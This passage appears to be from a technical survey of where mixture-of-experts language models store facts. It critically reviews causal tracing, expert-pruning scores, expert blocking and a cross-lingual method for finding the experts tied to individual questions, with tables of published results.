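ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact. The layer alone then explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. That maximum came from an artificial task that used the same noisy input as tracing.

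Hase and colleagues think that causal tracing shows where information passes during a run, while editing shows where a change can override that information, so they do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful edit to an expert would therefore be weak evidence that the expert had held the original fact. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) strengthens this objection. It describes a case where editing a single attention head could change behaviour as effectively as fine-tuning the entire model, which looked like very strong evidence, although the localisation was clearly wrong.

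Later work has not established a reliable link between tracing results and editing success. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden tokens instead of always writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Even the high figure does not contradict Hase and colleagues, who compared individual facts within a layer. Tracing and editing success can follow the same average pattern across layers even if tracing is useless for choosing where to edit a particular fact.

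Tracing can also give different locations for one fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. This is only one example, and the prompts were not exact paraphrases. One began "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in", which could just as well continue with "France" or "the world".

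None of these tests had an independent record of where the facts were stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out that judging one localisation method by the results of another is circular, because it measures only whether the two agree. So they chose the storage locations before training. They divided 1,200 invented personal profiles into six groups and trained two dense models on them, letting each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Existing methods for making a model forget the profiles suppressed the answers well, but they were imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the details. Even a simple method erased the details and resisted the attacks when the researchers applied it to the known weights.

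So where knowledge is stored can matter a great deal for erasing it, even though tracing did not help Hase and colleagues edit it. An experimenter could apply the same design to an MoE model by training new facts into chosen experts and checking whether removing experts reveals where they are stored. Success would show that the method can detect concentrated storage, but not that ordinary training concentrates facts in the same way.

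## Choosing which experts to remove

There are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ ways to remove half the experts from a single layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is too many to test. Most pruning methods therefore run the intact model on a sample of text, called the calibration set, and score each expert on its behaviour during that run. They then delete the lowest-scoring experts in each layer. A researcher looking for stored knowledge can use the same scores to remove the highest-scoring experts and see what the model loses. Both uses depend on the score identifying the experts that the model needs.

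### Scoring experts one at a time

The simplest score is frequency of use. If the calibration set has $N$ tokens and the router selects expert $i$ for $n_i$ of them, the score is

$$F_i = \frac{n_i}{N}$$

Ranking experts by how often the router selects them assumes that the most frequently selected experts matter most. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) reports that experts get very unequal use even after training with a load-balancing loss, so the frequencies differ enough to give a ranking. But an expert that runs only on a rare kind of text ranks low, even if the model performs much worse on that text without it.

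The mean router weight leaves out how often an expert runs. If $X_i$ is the set of tokens for which the router selects expert $i$, the score is

$$G_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{x \in X_i} g_i(x)$$

The assumption here is that the router gives more weight to experts that contribute more. Yet a large weight on a tiny output changes little, so other scores measure the output itself. The activation norm adds up the lengths of an expert's output vectors:

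$$A_i = \sum_{x \in X_i} \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$$

*Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs* (Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 criteria, and *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) reports that this one performed best. Because it is a sum, it still favours experts that run often. Dividing the sum by $n_i$ removes that advantage.

Lasby and colleagues' own score, router-weighted expert activation pruning (REAP), combines weight and output length:

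$$S_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{x \in X_i} g_i(x)\, \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$$

They derive it from the change in a layer's output when they delete expert $j$ and rescale the remaining weights to add up to one:

$$\Delta_j(x) = \sum_{k} g_k E_k(x) - \sum_{k \neq j} \frac{g_k}{1-g_j}\, E_k(x) \;\approx\; g_j E_j(x)$$

The approximation requires $g_j$ to be small, so that $1 - g_j$ is close to one. With eight active experts, the average weight is 1/8, and removing an expert of that weight increases the others' weights by 14%. Mixtral has two active experts, so the average weight is 1/2. Removing an expert of that weight doubles the other's weight, and the approximation is poor.

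The derivation also leaves out the replacement expert that the router would select after a removal. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, checked how much this matters in four models with six or eight active experts. They ranked experts by the exact change in the layer's output, including the replacement, and again by weighted output alone. The two rankings usually agreed on about 95% of the experts to delete, and on more than 85% in the worst case.

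An invented example shows how much the scores can differ. Out of 1,000 calibration tokens, a busy expert runs on 400, with a weight of 0.10 and an output of length 2 each time. A rare expert runs on 20, with a weight of 0.30 and an output of length 10.

| Score | Busy expert | Rare expert |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Mean router weight | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Activation norm, summed | 800 | 200 |
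| Activation norm, averaged | 2 | 10 |
| REAP | 0.2 | 3.0 |

Ranking experts by frequency or summed norm would remove the rare expert first, while any of the other three scores would put the busy one first. An expert that held a few facts about Canada and did little else would probably look like the rare expert.

The length of an expert's output is an imperfect measure of its effect on later layers, because the model rescales the vector to which it adds that output before each further step, always to a standard size. An output that points in the same direction as the existing vector mostly changes the vector's length, and the rescaling cancels most of that change. *FN-Prune* (Li and Xu, 2026) therefore scores an expert by how much subtracting its output changes the rescaled vector.

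The calibration text can matter more than the formula. Liu and colleagues deleted the least frequently used quarter of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they measured frequency on general web text, the model's score on EvalPlus, a test of writing short programs, fell from 87.1% to zero, but when they used programming examples, it was 86.2%. Ranking experts by averaged activation norm kept the score at 86.8% even with web text. Experts needed for code evidently run too rarely on web pages to score well on frequency, and the same could be true of experts needed for obscure facts. *AIMER* (2026) avoids calibration text by scoring experts from their parameters alone, but such a score cannot identify the experts used for a particular fact.

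### Choosing a set of experts together

If two experts do the same job, a separate score for each will tend to keep both or delete both, when the best choice is to keep one. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Experts are Equal*, dealt with this by comparing whole sets. For each layer they looked for the set $C$ of $r$ experts that best reproduced the intact layer's output:

$$\min_{|C| = r}\; \lVert Y_C(X) - Y(X) \rVert_F$$

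Here $Y(X)$ is the intact layer's output on all the calibration tokens, $Y_C(X)$ is its output with only the experts in $C$, and the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared differences. There are only 28 ways to keep six of the eight experts in a Mixtral layer and 70 ways to keep four, so they tried every one. Doing this for the whole model took about 30 minutes when keeping six experts and 90 minutes when keeping four.

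This method assumes that errors of equal size in a layer's output do equal harm. It also sums errors over the whole calibration set, so a fact that appears once in a million tokens has almost no influence on the choice of experts. That choice again depends on the calibration text. Web pages and mathematics problems led to the same six experts in only four of Mixtral's 32 layers.

An exhaustive search is impossible with 128 experts per layer. In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) give each expert a number between zero and one, rather than marking it as kept or deleted. They adjust all the numbers together to reduce the error, then keep the experts with the highest values. On Mixtral, where they could also search exhaustively, the two methods gave accuracies less than three percentage points apart.

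Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversifying the Expert Knowledge for Task-Agnostic Pruning in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, measure how much experts overlap. They give every expert in a layer the same inputs, regardless of which experts the router would have selected, and merge those that respond alike. In Mixtral's first layer, four of the eight experts had similarity scores above 0.7 with one another, where 1 means the same pattern of responses. Zhang and colleagues treat such experts as holding similar knowledge, but two experts could respond alike to most text and still differ on a few facts.

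### Testing the scores at single tokens

These scores summarise what experts do while the model runs normally. Engmann and colleagues tested whether such scores predict what happens when an expert is removed. They used four statistics: frequency of use, activation norm, mean router weight, and the standard deviation of an expert's activations. They did not test REAP. They tested each statistic on OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, at five layers spread through each model, which made 60 combinations, or cells.

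For each cell they took 200 token positions from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. At each position they ranked the active routed experts by the statistic, zeroed the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked experts separately, and compared how much each removal raised the next-token loss. If the statistic identifies important experts, removing the highest-ranked one should usually raise the loss more.

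The difference is reported as Cohen's $d$, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A cell had to pass a t-test with a p-value below 0.0025, the usual 0.05 divided by the 20 tests on each model. It also had to pass the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and is therefore less sensitive to a few extreme positions. No cell passed both tests.

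As a control, Engmann and colleagues repeated the experiment using the router's weight for each expert on the tested token. This weight can't help decide in advance which experts to delete, but testing it shows whether the experiment can detect anything. It passed the t-test at only one of the 15 layers tested, OLMoE's last, with $d = 0.231$ and a p-value of 0.0013 against a threshold of 0.01. They conclude that their null results are not due to too few positions.

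That conclusion is weaker than it looks. The largest effect among the 60 cells, for activation standard deviation in Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer, was 0.222, almost the same as the control's 0.231. It passed the t-test but was rejected because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036. The control's Wilcoxon p-value was 0.019, so the control also fails if both tests must meet the corrected threshold of 0.01.

The results also tend to go in one direction. The table summarises the effects that Engmann and colleagues report for each layer, with simple averages over the 15 cells for each statistic.

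| Ranking used | Cells with a positive effect | Range of $d$ | Average $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | 10 of 15 | −0.131 to 0.163 | 0.03 |
| Activation norm | 14 of 15 | −0.095 to 0.157 | 0.06 |
| Mean router weight | 8 of 15 | −0.095 to 0.129 | 0.01 |
| Activation standard deviation | 12 of 15 | −0.098 to 0.222 | 0.06 |
| Router weight on the token itself | 13 of 15 | −0.114 to 0.231 | 0.08 |

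Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent, as chance would produce, and for mean router weight they are. For activation norm, chance alone would make 14 or more of the 15 cells positive only about once in 2,000 tries if the cells were independent. They may not be fully independent, since they all use the same body of text. Activation norm probably predicts importance slightly, and nearly as well as the token's own router weight. The experiment could not have confirmed so small an effect, because with 200 positions a true $d$ would have to be about 0.27 to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected t-test. Engmann and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are wide, about 0.14 on either side, and claim only that no statistic is reliably positive.

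These effects may be weak partly because a change in a layer's output often doesn't carry through to the prediction. In both OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with larger router weights changed their layer's output more at every layer examined. But in OLMoE, larger changes correlated with larger effects on the model's final scores only in the last layer.

### Removing up to seven of eight active experts

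Engmann and colleagues attribute their null results to redundancy. They cite a test in which they removed up to seven of the eight active experts from one OLMoE layer at a time, starting with those with the highest router weights. Each test covered 500 positions. The table gives the mean rise in loss in nats. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 15 is the last.

| Layer | One expert removed | Two removed | Four removed | Seven removed |
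|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

Removing one expert from layer 15 did about as much harm as removing seven from layer 9. Engmann and colleagues infer that pruning can succeed without finding the unimportant experts. If almost any removal in the early and middle layers is harmless, choosing experts there at random or by a useless score will appear to work.

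The experiment supports this for the average token when one layer loses experts at one position. The other layers and the other positions that attention can draw on are intact. By contrast, pruning removes experts from every layer and for every token, so small errors can build up.

Losses at some positions were larger than the averages, in the earlier layers as well as in the last. Removing seven experts from layer 9 cut the right token's probability by more than half at the worst-hit 5% of positions. Even in layer 0, the cut was over a third at the worst-hit 5%. Engmann and colleagues did not measure factual recall, and their results do not rule out that a fact depends on one expert in layer 9.

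The comparison of high- and low-ranked experts is also a limited test of ranking by frequency, because both experts are already active at the tested position and the experiment measures only the harm per use. The total harm from deleting an expert also depends on how often it runs. If removing either of two experts does equal harm per use, but one runs ten times as often, deleting that one does about ten times the damage. Frequency could therefore be a sensible guide to pruning even if it doesn't predict harm per use at all.

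All three models have at least 60 routed experts per layer, and Engmann and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold in a model such as Mixtral. The results may not hold there, because when Jaiswal and colleagues removed single experts from Mixtral, most removals had little effect on perplexity but a few made it rise abruptly. These few experts were important across different tasks and datasets.

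### When the choice matters in whole models

Random pruning did far worse than other methods in tests on whole models, which suggests that many choices of experts are harmful there. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues removed half the experts from every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The intact model solved 96.4%. It solved none after random pruning, 66.3% after pruning by frequency and 94.7% after pruning by REAP. GLM-4.5-Air solved 27.1% after random pruning and 96.6% after REAP.

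Engmann and colleagues' audit included neither model, but it did include OLMoE. Li and Xu pruned the same version of OLMoE and also tested it on WikiText-2. Deleting the least-used half of the experts in each layer raised perplexity from 15.4 to 49.1, while using their own score to choose the same number of experts raised it to only 32.5. When they deleted a quarter of the experts, their score did no better than frequency of use. They ran each test once and had chosen the formula for their score partly for its results on OLMoE, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the choice of experts seems to matter much more under heavy pruning than at a single token.

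Removing experts according to a poor score can also be worse than removing them at random. In tests by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues, Mixtral with two of the eight experts removed from each layer solved 20.2% of GSM8K problems after random pruning and only 9.0% after pruning by frequency. Lu, Liu and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2024. Averaged over eight benchmarks, Mixtral scored 64.2% when their search chose the experts, 63.0% when the experts were chosen at random and 60.8% when they were chosen by frequency.

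REAP worked on mathematics, but it may not find the experts that a particular fact depends on. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues calibrated it on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, which use the same methods repeatedly, whereas a particular fact may not appear in the calibration text. On MMLU, the benchmark in Lu, Liu and colleagues' set that depends most on factual knowledge, the model scored higher when experts were removed at random than when their search chose them, by 60.8% to 58.7% with two experts removed per layer and by 49.2% to 47.3% with four. To find the experts that a fact depends on, an experimenter has to score experts on prompts that require that fact, as Bandarkar and colleagues did by contrasting correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

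## Removing the experts used for particular facts

An experimenter can look for the experts a model uses to recall a whole type of fact, such as the capitals of countries, or to answer a single question. Li and colleagues studied types of fact, testing Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE and Mixtral on twelve relations from a 2024 dataset by Hernandez and colleagues. The relations included a country's capital, a country's language, a person's birthplace and the colour of a fruit's flesh.

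### Blocking the experts behind a type of fact

To choose the experts, they first scored the hidden units inside them. Let $u$ be a token's vector just before the layer's experts run, $v$ the vector that one hidden unit of expert $j$ adds, and $g_j$ the expert's router weight. The unit's importance is

$$I(v) = \log p(\text{answer} \mid u + g_j v) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid u)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the right answer if the model turned the vector directly into a prediction. A unit that doubles the probability of "Ottawa" scores log 2, or about 0.69. For each relation, Li and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring units, ranked the routed experts by how many of those units each contained, and blocked the top one, five and ten. They don't specify whether they zeroed the experts or let the router choose replacements, but they remark that OLMoE's router selects alternatives after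 a removal, which suggests rerouting.

This score favours experts that directly raise the probability of the answer. An expert that marks Canada as a country may be essential but barely raise the probability of "Ottawa" at its own layer. All the experts named in the results are in layer 16 or later of Qwen1.5-MoE's 24 layers, and in layer 10 or later of OLMoE's 16.

The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, for two of the relations.

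| Relation | Model | Intact | 1 blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Capitals | OLMoE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Capitals | Mixtral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Languages | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Languages | OLMoE | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Languages | Mixtral | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

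The same fall in MRR can occur with different numbers of wrong answers. MRR would fall from 1.00 to 0.50 if every right answer slipped from first place to second, and to about 0.50 if half stayed first and the other half dropped far down the ranking. The share of right answers still in the top ten would help distinguish these cases, but Li and colleagues report only MRR after blocking.

Li and colleagues report in their abstract a "76% drop" for OLMoE, compared with 43% for Qwen1.5-MoE on geographic facts. The 43% roughly matches Qwen1.5-MoE's fall from 0.71 to 0.40 on capitals, but the 76% matches nothing in the results. OLMoE's MRR on capitals fell *to* 0.76, a drop of 24%, and its largest proportional drop on any of the twelve relations was 46%, for fruit colours. Li and colleagues posted a revised version in June 2025, but the abstract in the conference proceedings that July still gives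 76%. The mistake matters because they use the two figures to argue that a deep model with shared experts withstands the loss of experts better than a shallow one without them. On capitals, OLMoE, the shallow model, had the smaller proportional drop.

The other ten relations give their argument more support. Each cell shows MRR before and after blocking ten experts.

| Relation | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE | Mixtral |
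|---|---|---|---|
| Person's birthplace | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Person's religion | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.44 → 0.44 | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Work location | 0.45 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.52 | 0.61 → 0.58 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 | 0.74 → 0.56 |
| Category of an object | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.66 | 0.76 → 0.72 |
| Gender associated with a job | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.55 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
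| Age associated with a job | 0.22 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.35 → 0.58 |
| Antonym of an adjective | 0.60 → 0.53 | 0.67 → 0.58 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| First letter of a word | 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.79 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.99 |
| Last letter of a word | 0.27 → 0.12 | 0.12 → 0.08 | 0.95 → 0.68 |

Averaged over all twelve relations, blocking ten experts lowered the score by 0.17 in OLMoE, 0.05 in Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.04 in Mixtral. Depth and shared experts could explain why OLMoE was the most fragile, but there are other possible reasons. Mixtral has no shared experts, yet it lost the least, even though the ten blocked experts made up 3.9% of its routed experts, compared with 1.0% in OLMoE and 0.7% in Qwen1.5-MoE. Li and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts may have started training as copies of one dense network, which would leave them similar enough to stand in for one another.

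In Qwen1.5-MoE, the blocking also missed most of the units that the paper's score ranked as important, because about 75% of the top 100 were in shared experts, which were not blocked. Those experts could have supplied much of what the model needed, so the small losses in that model don't show that its facts are spread over many routed experts.

Li and colleagues conclude that geographic facts depend on a few specialised experts, while knowledge about objects is spread more widely. The results support this only for capitals in Qwen1.5-MoE. Removing experts barely affected that model's recall of languages and birthplaces, which are also geographic, and affected its recall of fruit colours more. OLMoE lost more on the first letters of words than on capitals, but naming a word's first letter hardly requires recalling a fact about the world.

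Even the large fall on capitals is hard to trace to particular experts. Li and colleagues single out expert 48 in layer 21 of Qwen1.5-MoE, which ranks second for capitals, as a core expert behind the fall. But blocking the top five experts lowered MRR only to 0.68. It fell to 0.40 when they also blocked the experts ranked sixth to tenth, which they do not name. Those five may be the important ones, or they may make up for the loss of the top five, so that MRR falls that far only when all ten are blocked. Blocking the sixth to tenth on their own would help show which is true.

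Another named expert, 59 in layer 20, ranks first for both capitals and birthplaces and second for languages. Blocking it alone lowered the score on capitals by only 0.03, but it had a large effect when the routing was disturbed. Suppressing one attention head in layer 19 lowered MRR by 29%, and forcing expert 59 to run brought MRR back to 85% of its original value. The researchers did not force a different expert to run for comparison, so forcing any expert usually active on such prompts might have produced some of that recovery.

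The blocking experiment has no random control either. Li and colleagues did not block ten other late-layer experts, or block the experts for capitals and then ask about languages. Qwen1.5-MoE lost little on some relations, so blocking ten late-layer experts does not always break the model, and general damage is a less likely explanation for its loss on capitals. This argument does not apply to OLMoE, which did worse on most relations. Li and colleagues also don't give the number of questions per relation or any margin of error. If a relation had 25 questions, one answer slipping from first place to second would lower MRR by 0.02, as much as Qwen1.5-MoE lost on languages. MRR rose by 0.14 and 0.23 for the age associated with a job, which suggests that changes of that size can occur without any loss of knowledge, at least where the model starts with a low score.

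### Limiting how many experts run in every layer

Li and colleagues also tested how few experts the models can work with. They limited how many of the router's chosen experts could run, in every layer at once, rather than blocking particular experts. The table shows results for Qwen1.5-MoE, averaged over the relations. HIT@10 is the share of right answers that appear in the model's top ten predictions.

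| Experts running in each layer | HIT@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Router's first choice only, no shared expert | 0 | 0 |
| Shared expert only | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Shared expert and the router's second choice | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Shared expert and the router's first choice | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Shared expert and the router's first two choices | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Shared expert and all four choices (normal) | 0.85 | 0.63 |

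The model kept nearly all of its factual recall with one routed expert per layer instead of four, as long as the shared expert also ran. Mixtral's HIT@10 was 0.86 with one expert per layer and 0.90 with its usual two. OLMoE needed more experts. Its HIT@10 was between 0.15 and 0.19 with one expert per layer, 0.81 with three, and 0.83 with either four or the usual eight.

They infer that a small subset of experts holds the core knowledge. But the router's first choice changes with every token and question, so these tests limit how many experts run at once, not how many hold the facts. A model could use a single expert per layer for each fact and still use all of its experts over a thousand facts. The gap between the first and second choices, 0.82 against 0.04, is more interesting because the same number of experts run in both cases. It suggests that the router's first choice does something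 that its second choice cannot do alone. But the second choice has a lower weight by definition, so its contribution may have been too small.

OLMoE collapses when limited to one expert per layer, although Engmann and colleagues found that it tolerates losing seven of its eight active experts in a single early or middle layer. Their test changed only one layer at one position, so the damage could not spread as far. Limiting every layer to one expert removes 112 of the 128 experts that OLMoE normally runs on each token, and every layer after the first receives an input distorted by earlier removals. The removals affect both the subject of the question and the last word, so attention has no intact copy of the subject to draw on.

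The router weights may also have contributed to the failure with one expert. OLMoE does not rescale these weights, so under its normal rule a single expert adds a much smaller vector than eight experts together. The model could therefore fail partly because the expert's output is too weak, even if the relevant knowledge is still there.

### An early model with experts for single words

Two years before these tests, *Memory Augmented Language Models through Mixture of Word Experts* (dos Santos, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model in which developers, rather than training, decide which expert handles which text. Each MoE layer has about 32,000 small experts, and a fixed table assigns every word to one of them. Some experts handle several words. The expert for "Turing" runs whenever that word appears, so it can learn what tends to appear near the word.

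To test how much the model relied on these experts, dos Santos and colleagues switched off those for knowledge-rich words, mostly taken from names in the database Wikidata, during both fine-tuning and inference. They left the experts for common word pieces running. The share of answers to trivia questions in TriviaQA that matched the reference exactly fell from 35.1% to 25.6%. Fine-tuning never changed the experts' weights, so anything they supplied came from pretraining. A dense T5 model of the same base size scored 24.2%, so the experts for knowledge-rich words may have provided most of the advantage over a model without experts.

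In some selected examples, switching off one expert was enough to change the answer. Without the expert for "Neptune", the model named Uranus instead of Triton as Neptune's main satellite. This design could plausibly store facts in particular experts because each word always goes to the same expert, and no other expert runs in its place if it is removed. In an ordinary MoE model, experts specialise in this way only if training leads them to, and the router can choose other experts when one is missing.

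### Finding the experts behind a single question

Blocking the experts chosen for a whole relation cannot separate the fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital from the general skill of naming capitals. Li and colleagues report that questions about different countries' capitals use many of the same hidden units in Qwen1.5-MoE's shared experts. If routed experts work similarly, the experts chosen for a relation will tend to be those used for all of its questions.

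Bandarkar and colleagues look for experts tied to one question by asking it in many languages. A model often answers a question about an obscure fact correctly in some languages but not in others. Since the question is the same, differences in routing between the correct and incorrect answers may point to experts that help retrieve the fact. They call the method XICI, for cross-lingual inconsistency for contrastive identification. It assumes that the model stores most facts in a form accessible from any language, and fails in some languages because the question takes a different route through the experts. They cite evidence for this assumption, but also a study that found widespread exceptions for less common facts, which are the kind they use.

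The 783 questions come from three sets: 383 from ECLeKTic in 12 languages, 250 from MultiLoKo in 31, and 150 on prehistory from Global MMLU in 42. One prehistory question is which species people usually associate with the first stone tools (*Homo habilis*). The method can use only questions on which a model gives mixed results across languages, which left 482 questions for GLM-4.5-Air and 419 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

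For each question $q$ in language $\ell$, Bandarkar and colleagues record the weight of every expert $e$ and average it over all the tokens of the prompt and the model's answer. They call an expert's weight zero on tokens where it does not run. From this average, $\bar g_{q,\ell}(e)$, they subtract the expert's average over all $N$ questions in the same language:

$$\Delta_{q,\ell}(e) = \bar g_{q,\ell}(e) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \bar g_{j,\ell}(e)$$

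An expert that runs on all French text will have a high average weight in French, so the subtraction excludes it. Two further filters exclude general-purpose experts. The method ignores the first and last six layers of Qwen3 and the first and last five MoE layers of GLM-4.5-Air, where routing depends strongly on the language. It also ignores any expert whose weight is in the top 1% on more than 5% of the questions in a set.

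The remaining experts go through a one-sided Mann-Whitney test, which compares two groups by the order of their values. Suppose the model answers correctly in four languages, where an expert's $\Delta$ values are 0.031, 0.024, 0.019 and 0.012, and wrongly in three, where they are 0.008, 0.003 and −0.004. Every value in the first group is higher than every value in the second. There are 35 ways to choose which three of the seven values belong to the wrong answers, and only one gives this separation, so the p-value is 1/35, or 0.029, and the expert passes the threshold of 0.05. If the highest value in the second group were 0.015 instead of 0.008, it would exceed one value in the first group. The p-value would be 2/35, or 0.057, and the expert would fail.

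Qwen3's eligible layers have about 4,600 experts before the filter on frequently used experts, so over 200 could pass this test by chance on a single question. The method therefore also requires the median $\Delta$ for the correct answers to exceed the median for the wrong ones by more than 0.01 in GLM-4.5-Air or 0.005 in Qwen3. In the invented example the medians are 0.0215 and 0.003, so the expert passes in either model. For comparison, a layer's weights add up to one, so each of its 128 experts would have an average weight of 0.0078 if the router used them evenly.

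If more than 25 experts pass, Bandarkar and colleagues keep the 25 with the best combined rank on the test statistic and the size of the difference. They then mute the selected experts together, letting the router choose replacements, and ask the question again in every language. They report that the cap affects only a minority of questions. It probably affects most of those on prehistory, where an average of 24.0 experts were selected in GLM-4.5-Air and 22.8 in Qwen3.

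### How many correct answers the models lost

Overall, GLM-4.5-Air lost 48.0% of its correct answers and Qwen3 lost 35.5%. The losses were about 7% when another question's experts were removed instead, and 4% to 5% when random experts were removed. The table gives the losses for each set of questions.

| Model and question set | Average number muted | Experts for this question | Experts for another question | Random experts |
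|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, ECLeKTic | 21.9 | 43.7% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, MultiLoKo | 15.2 | 50.1% | 6.6% | 4.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, prehistory | 24.0 | 47.5% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3, ECLeKTic | 16.9 | 33.2% | 7.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3, MultiLoKo | 9.1 | 34.5% | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3, prehistory | 22.8 | 37.6% | 7.6% | 5.1% |

The results are similar across question sets that differ in subject, number of languages and method of translation, so they probably don't depend on a quirk of one dataset. They also don't depend much on the number of experts muted. Qwen3 lost about the same share of answers on MultiLoKo as on ECLeKTic, even though barely half as many experts were muted for MultiLoKo.

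The prehistory questions also help test whether the method finds experts for a subject rather than a fact. The separate figures suggest that Bandarkar and colleagues drew each control question from the same set as the question being tested, so the control experts for a prehistory question probably came from another prehistory question. If these were experts for prehistory in general, removing them would have done much more harm than removing the control experts did in the other sets, where questions cover many subjects, but the losses were only slightly higher.

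The percentages count each language's answer to a question separately. GLM-4.5-Air had 3,789 correct answers to 381 questions, and Qwen3 had 2,536 to 325. Muting left 69 of the 381 questions (18%) and 38 of the 325 (12%) with no correct answer in any language. These are the clearest cases in which a model seems to have lost a fact altogether. Bandarkar and colleagues do not give the equivalent numbers for the control sets, and a question answered correctly in only one language could lose that answer by chance. But the average question had at least five correct answers, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the cases.

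Some wrong answers became right. Wrong answers outnumbered right ones, so even a low rate of correction could add many right answers. The published rates imply that, after the selected experts were removed, GLM-4.5-Air lost about 1,820 correct answers and gained about 265, so its total fell by 41%, while Qwen3's total fell by 26%. After random removals, gains outnumbered losses in both models, by about 75 answers in GLM-4.5-Air and 110 in Qwen3. Random removal probably did not improve the models. On questions where a model is often wrong, random variation has more wrong answers to correct than right ones to spoil. Much of the 4% to 5% loss with random experts may be such variation, which would make the selected experts' effect stand out more.

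Qwen3-30B-A3B also graded the answers that did not match the reference exactly. Bandarkar and colleagues checked its grading by hand and expect it to be less reliable in languages with little training text. Such errors would affect the selected and control sets alike, so they are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 or 40 points.

### English paraphrases in place of translations

Bandarkar and colleagues repeated the procedure on MultiLoKo with eleven English wordings of each question to test whether the method needs more than one language.

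| | GLM-4.5-Air, paraphrases | GLM-4.5-Air, translations | Qwen3, paraphrases | Qwen3, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of each question | 11 | 31 | 11 | 31 |
| Questions with mixed results | 76 | 158 | 125 | 139 |
| Questions with experts found | 47 | 125 | 56 | 102 |
| Average number of experts muted | 9.7 | 15.2 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Correct answers lost | 34.5% | 50.1% | 18.2% | 34.5% |

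The losses were smaller with paraphrases but still substantial in GLM-4.5-Air. Every version was in English, so it is less likely that the method merely finds experts for particular languages or scripts. The comparison has no control of its own that removes random experts or those found for other questions, so it is uncertain how much of Qwen3's 18.2% loss is specific to the question.

Bandarkar and colleagues give two reasons for the smaller losses. The paraphrases are similar to one another, so routing varies less, and there are fewer of them, which weakens the statistical test. In Qwen3 the number of experts muted was almost the same in both versions, so either the paraphrases must have identified less important experts or the facts must have been harder to disable. The second possibility is worth considering because these MultiLoKo questions were originally written in English, and models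 may have more ways of retrieving such facts from an English prompt than from a translation.

### Which facts the method can test

The method does not work on facts that the model always gets right, such as the capital of France. The three question sets contained only nine such facts for GLM-4.5-Air and six for Qwen3, because the questions are so difficult. Bandarkar and colleagues argue that a model must store a fact in a complex, redundant way to answer correctly in every language, which would make such a fact hard to localise by any method. If so, their results come from the facts most likely to depend on a few experts, and the loss rates would be lower for common knowledge.

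Bandarkar and colleagues' own data support the same conclusion. When a model answered a question correctly in over 80% of languages, muting the selected experts did markedly less harm. Such facts may be stored more robustly, or the test may pick the wrong experts because it has few wrong answers to compare. With 12 languages and one wrong answer, the lowest p-value an exact test can give is 1/12, or 0.083, so no expert can pass. But having few correct answers would weaken the test just as much, and they report no similar drop in harm in that case. Robust storage is therefore the better explanation, although they call it speculative.

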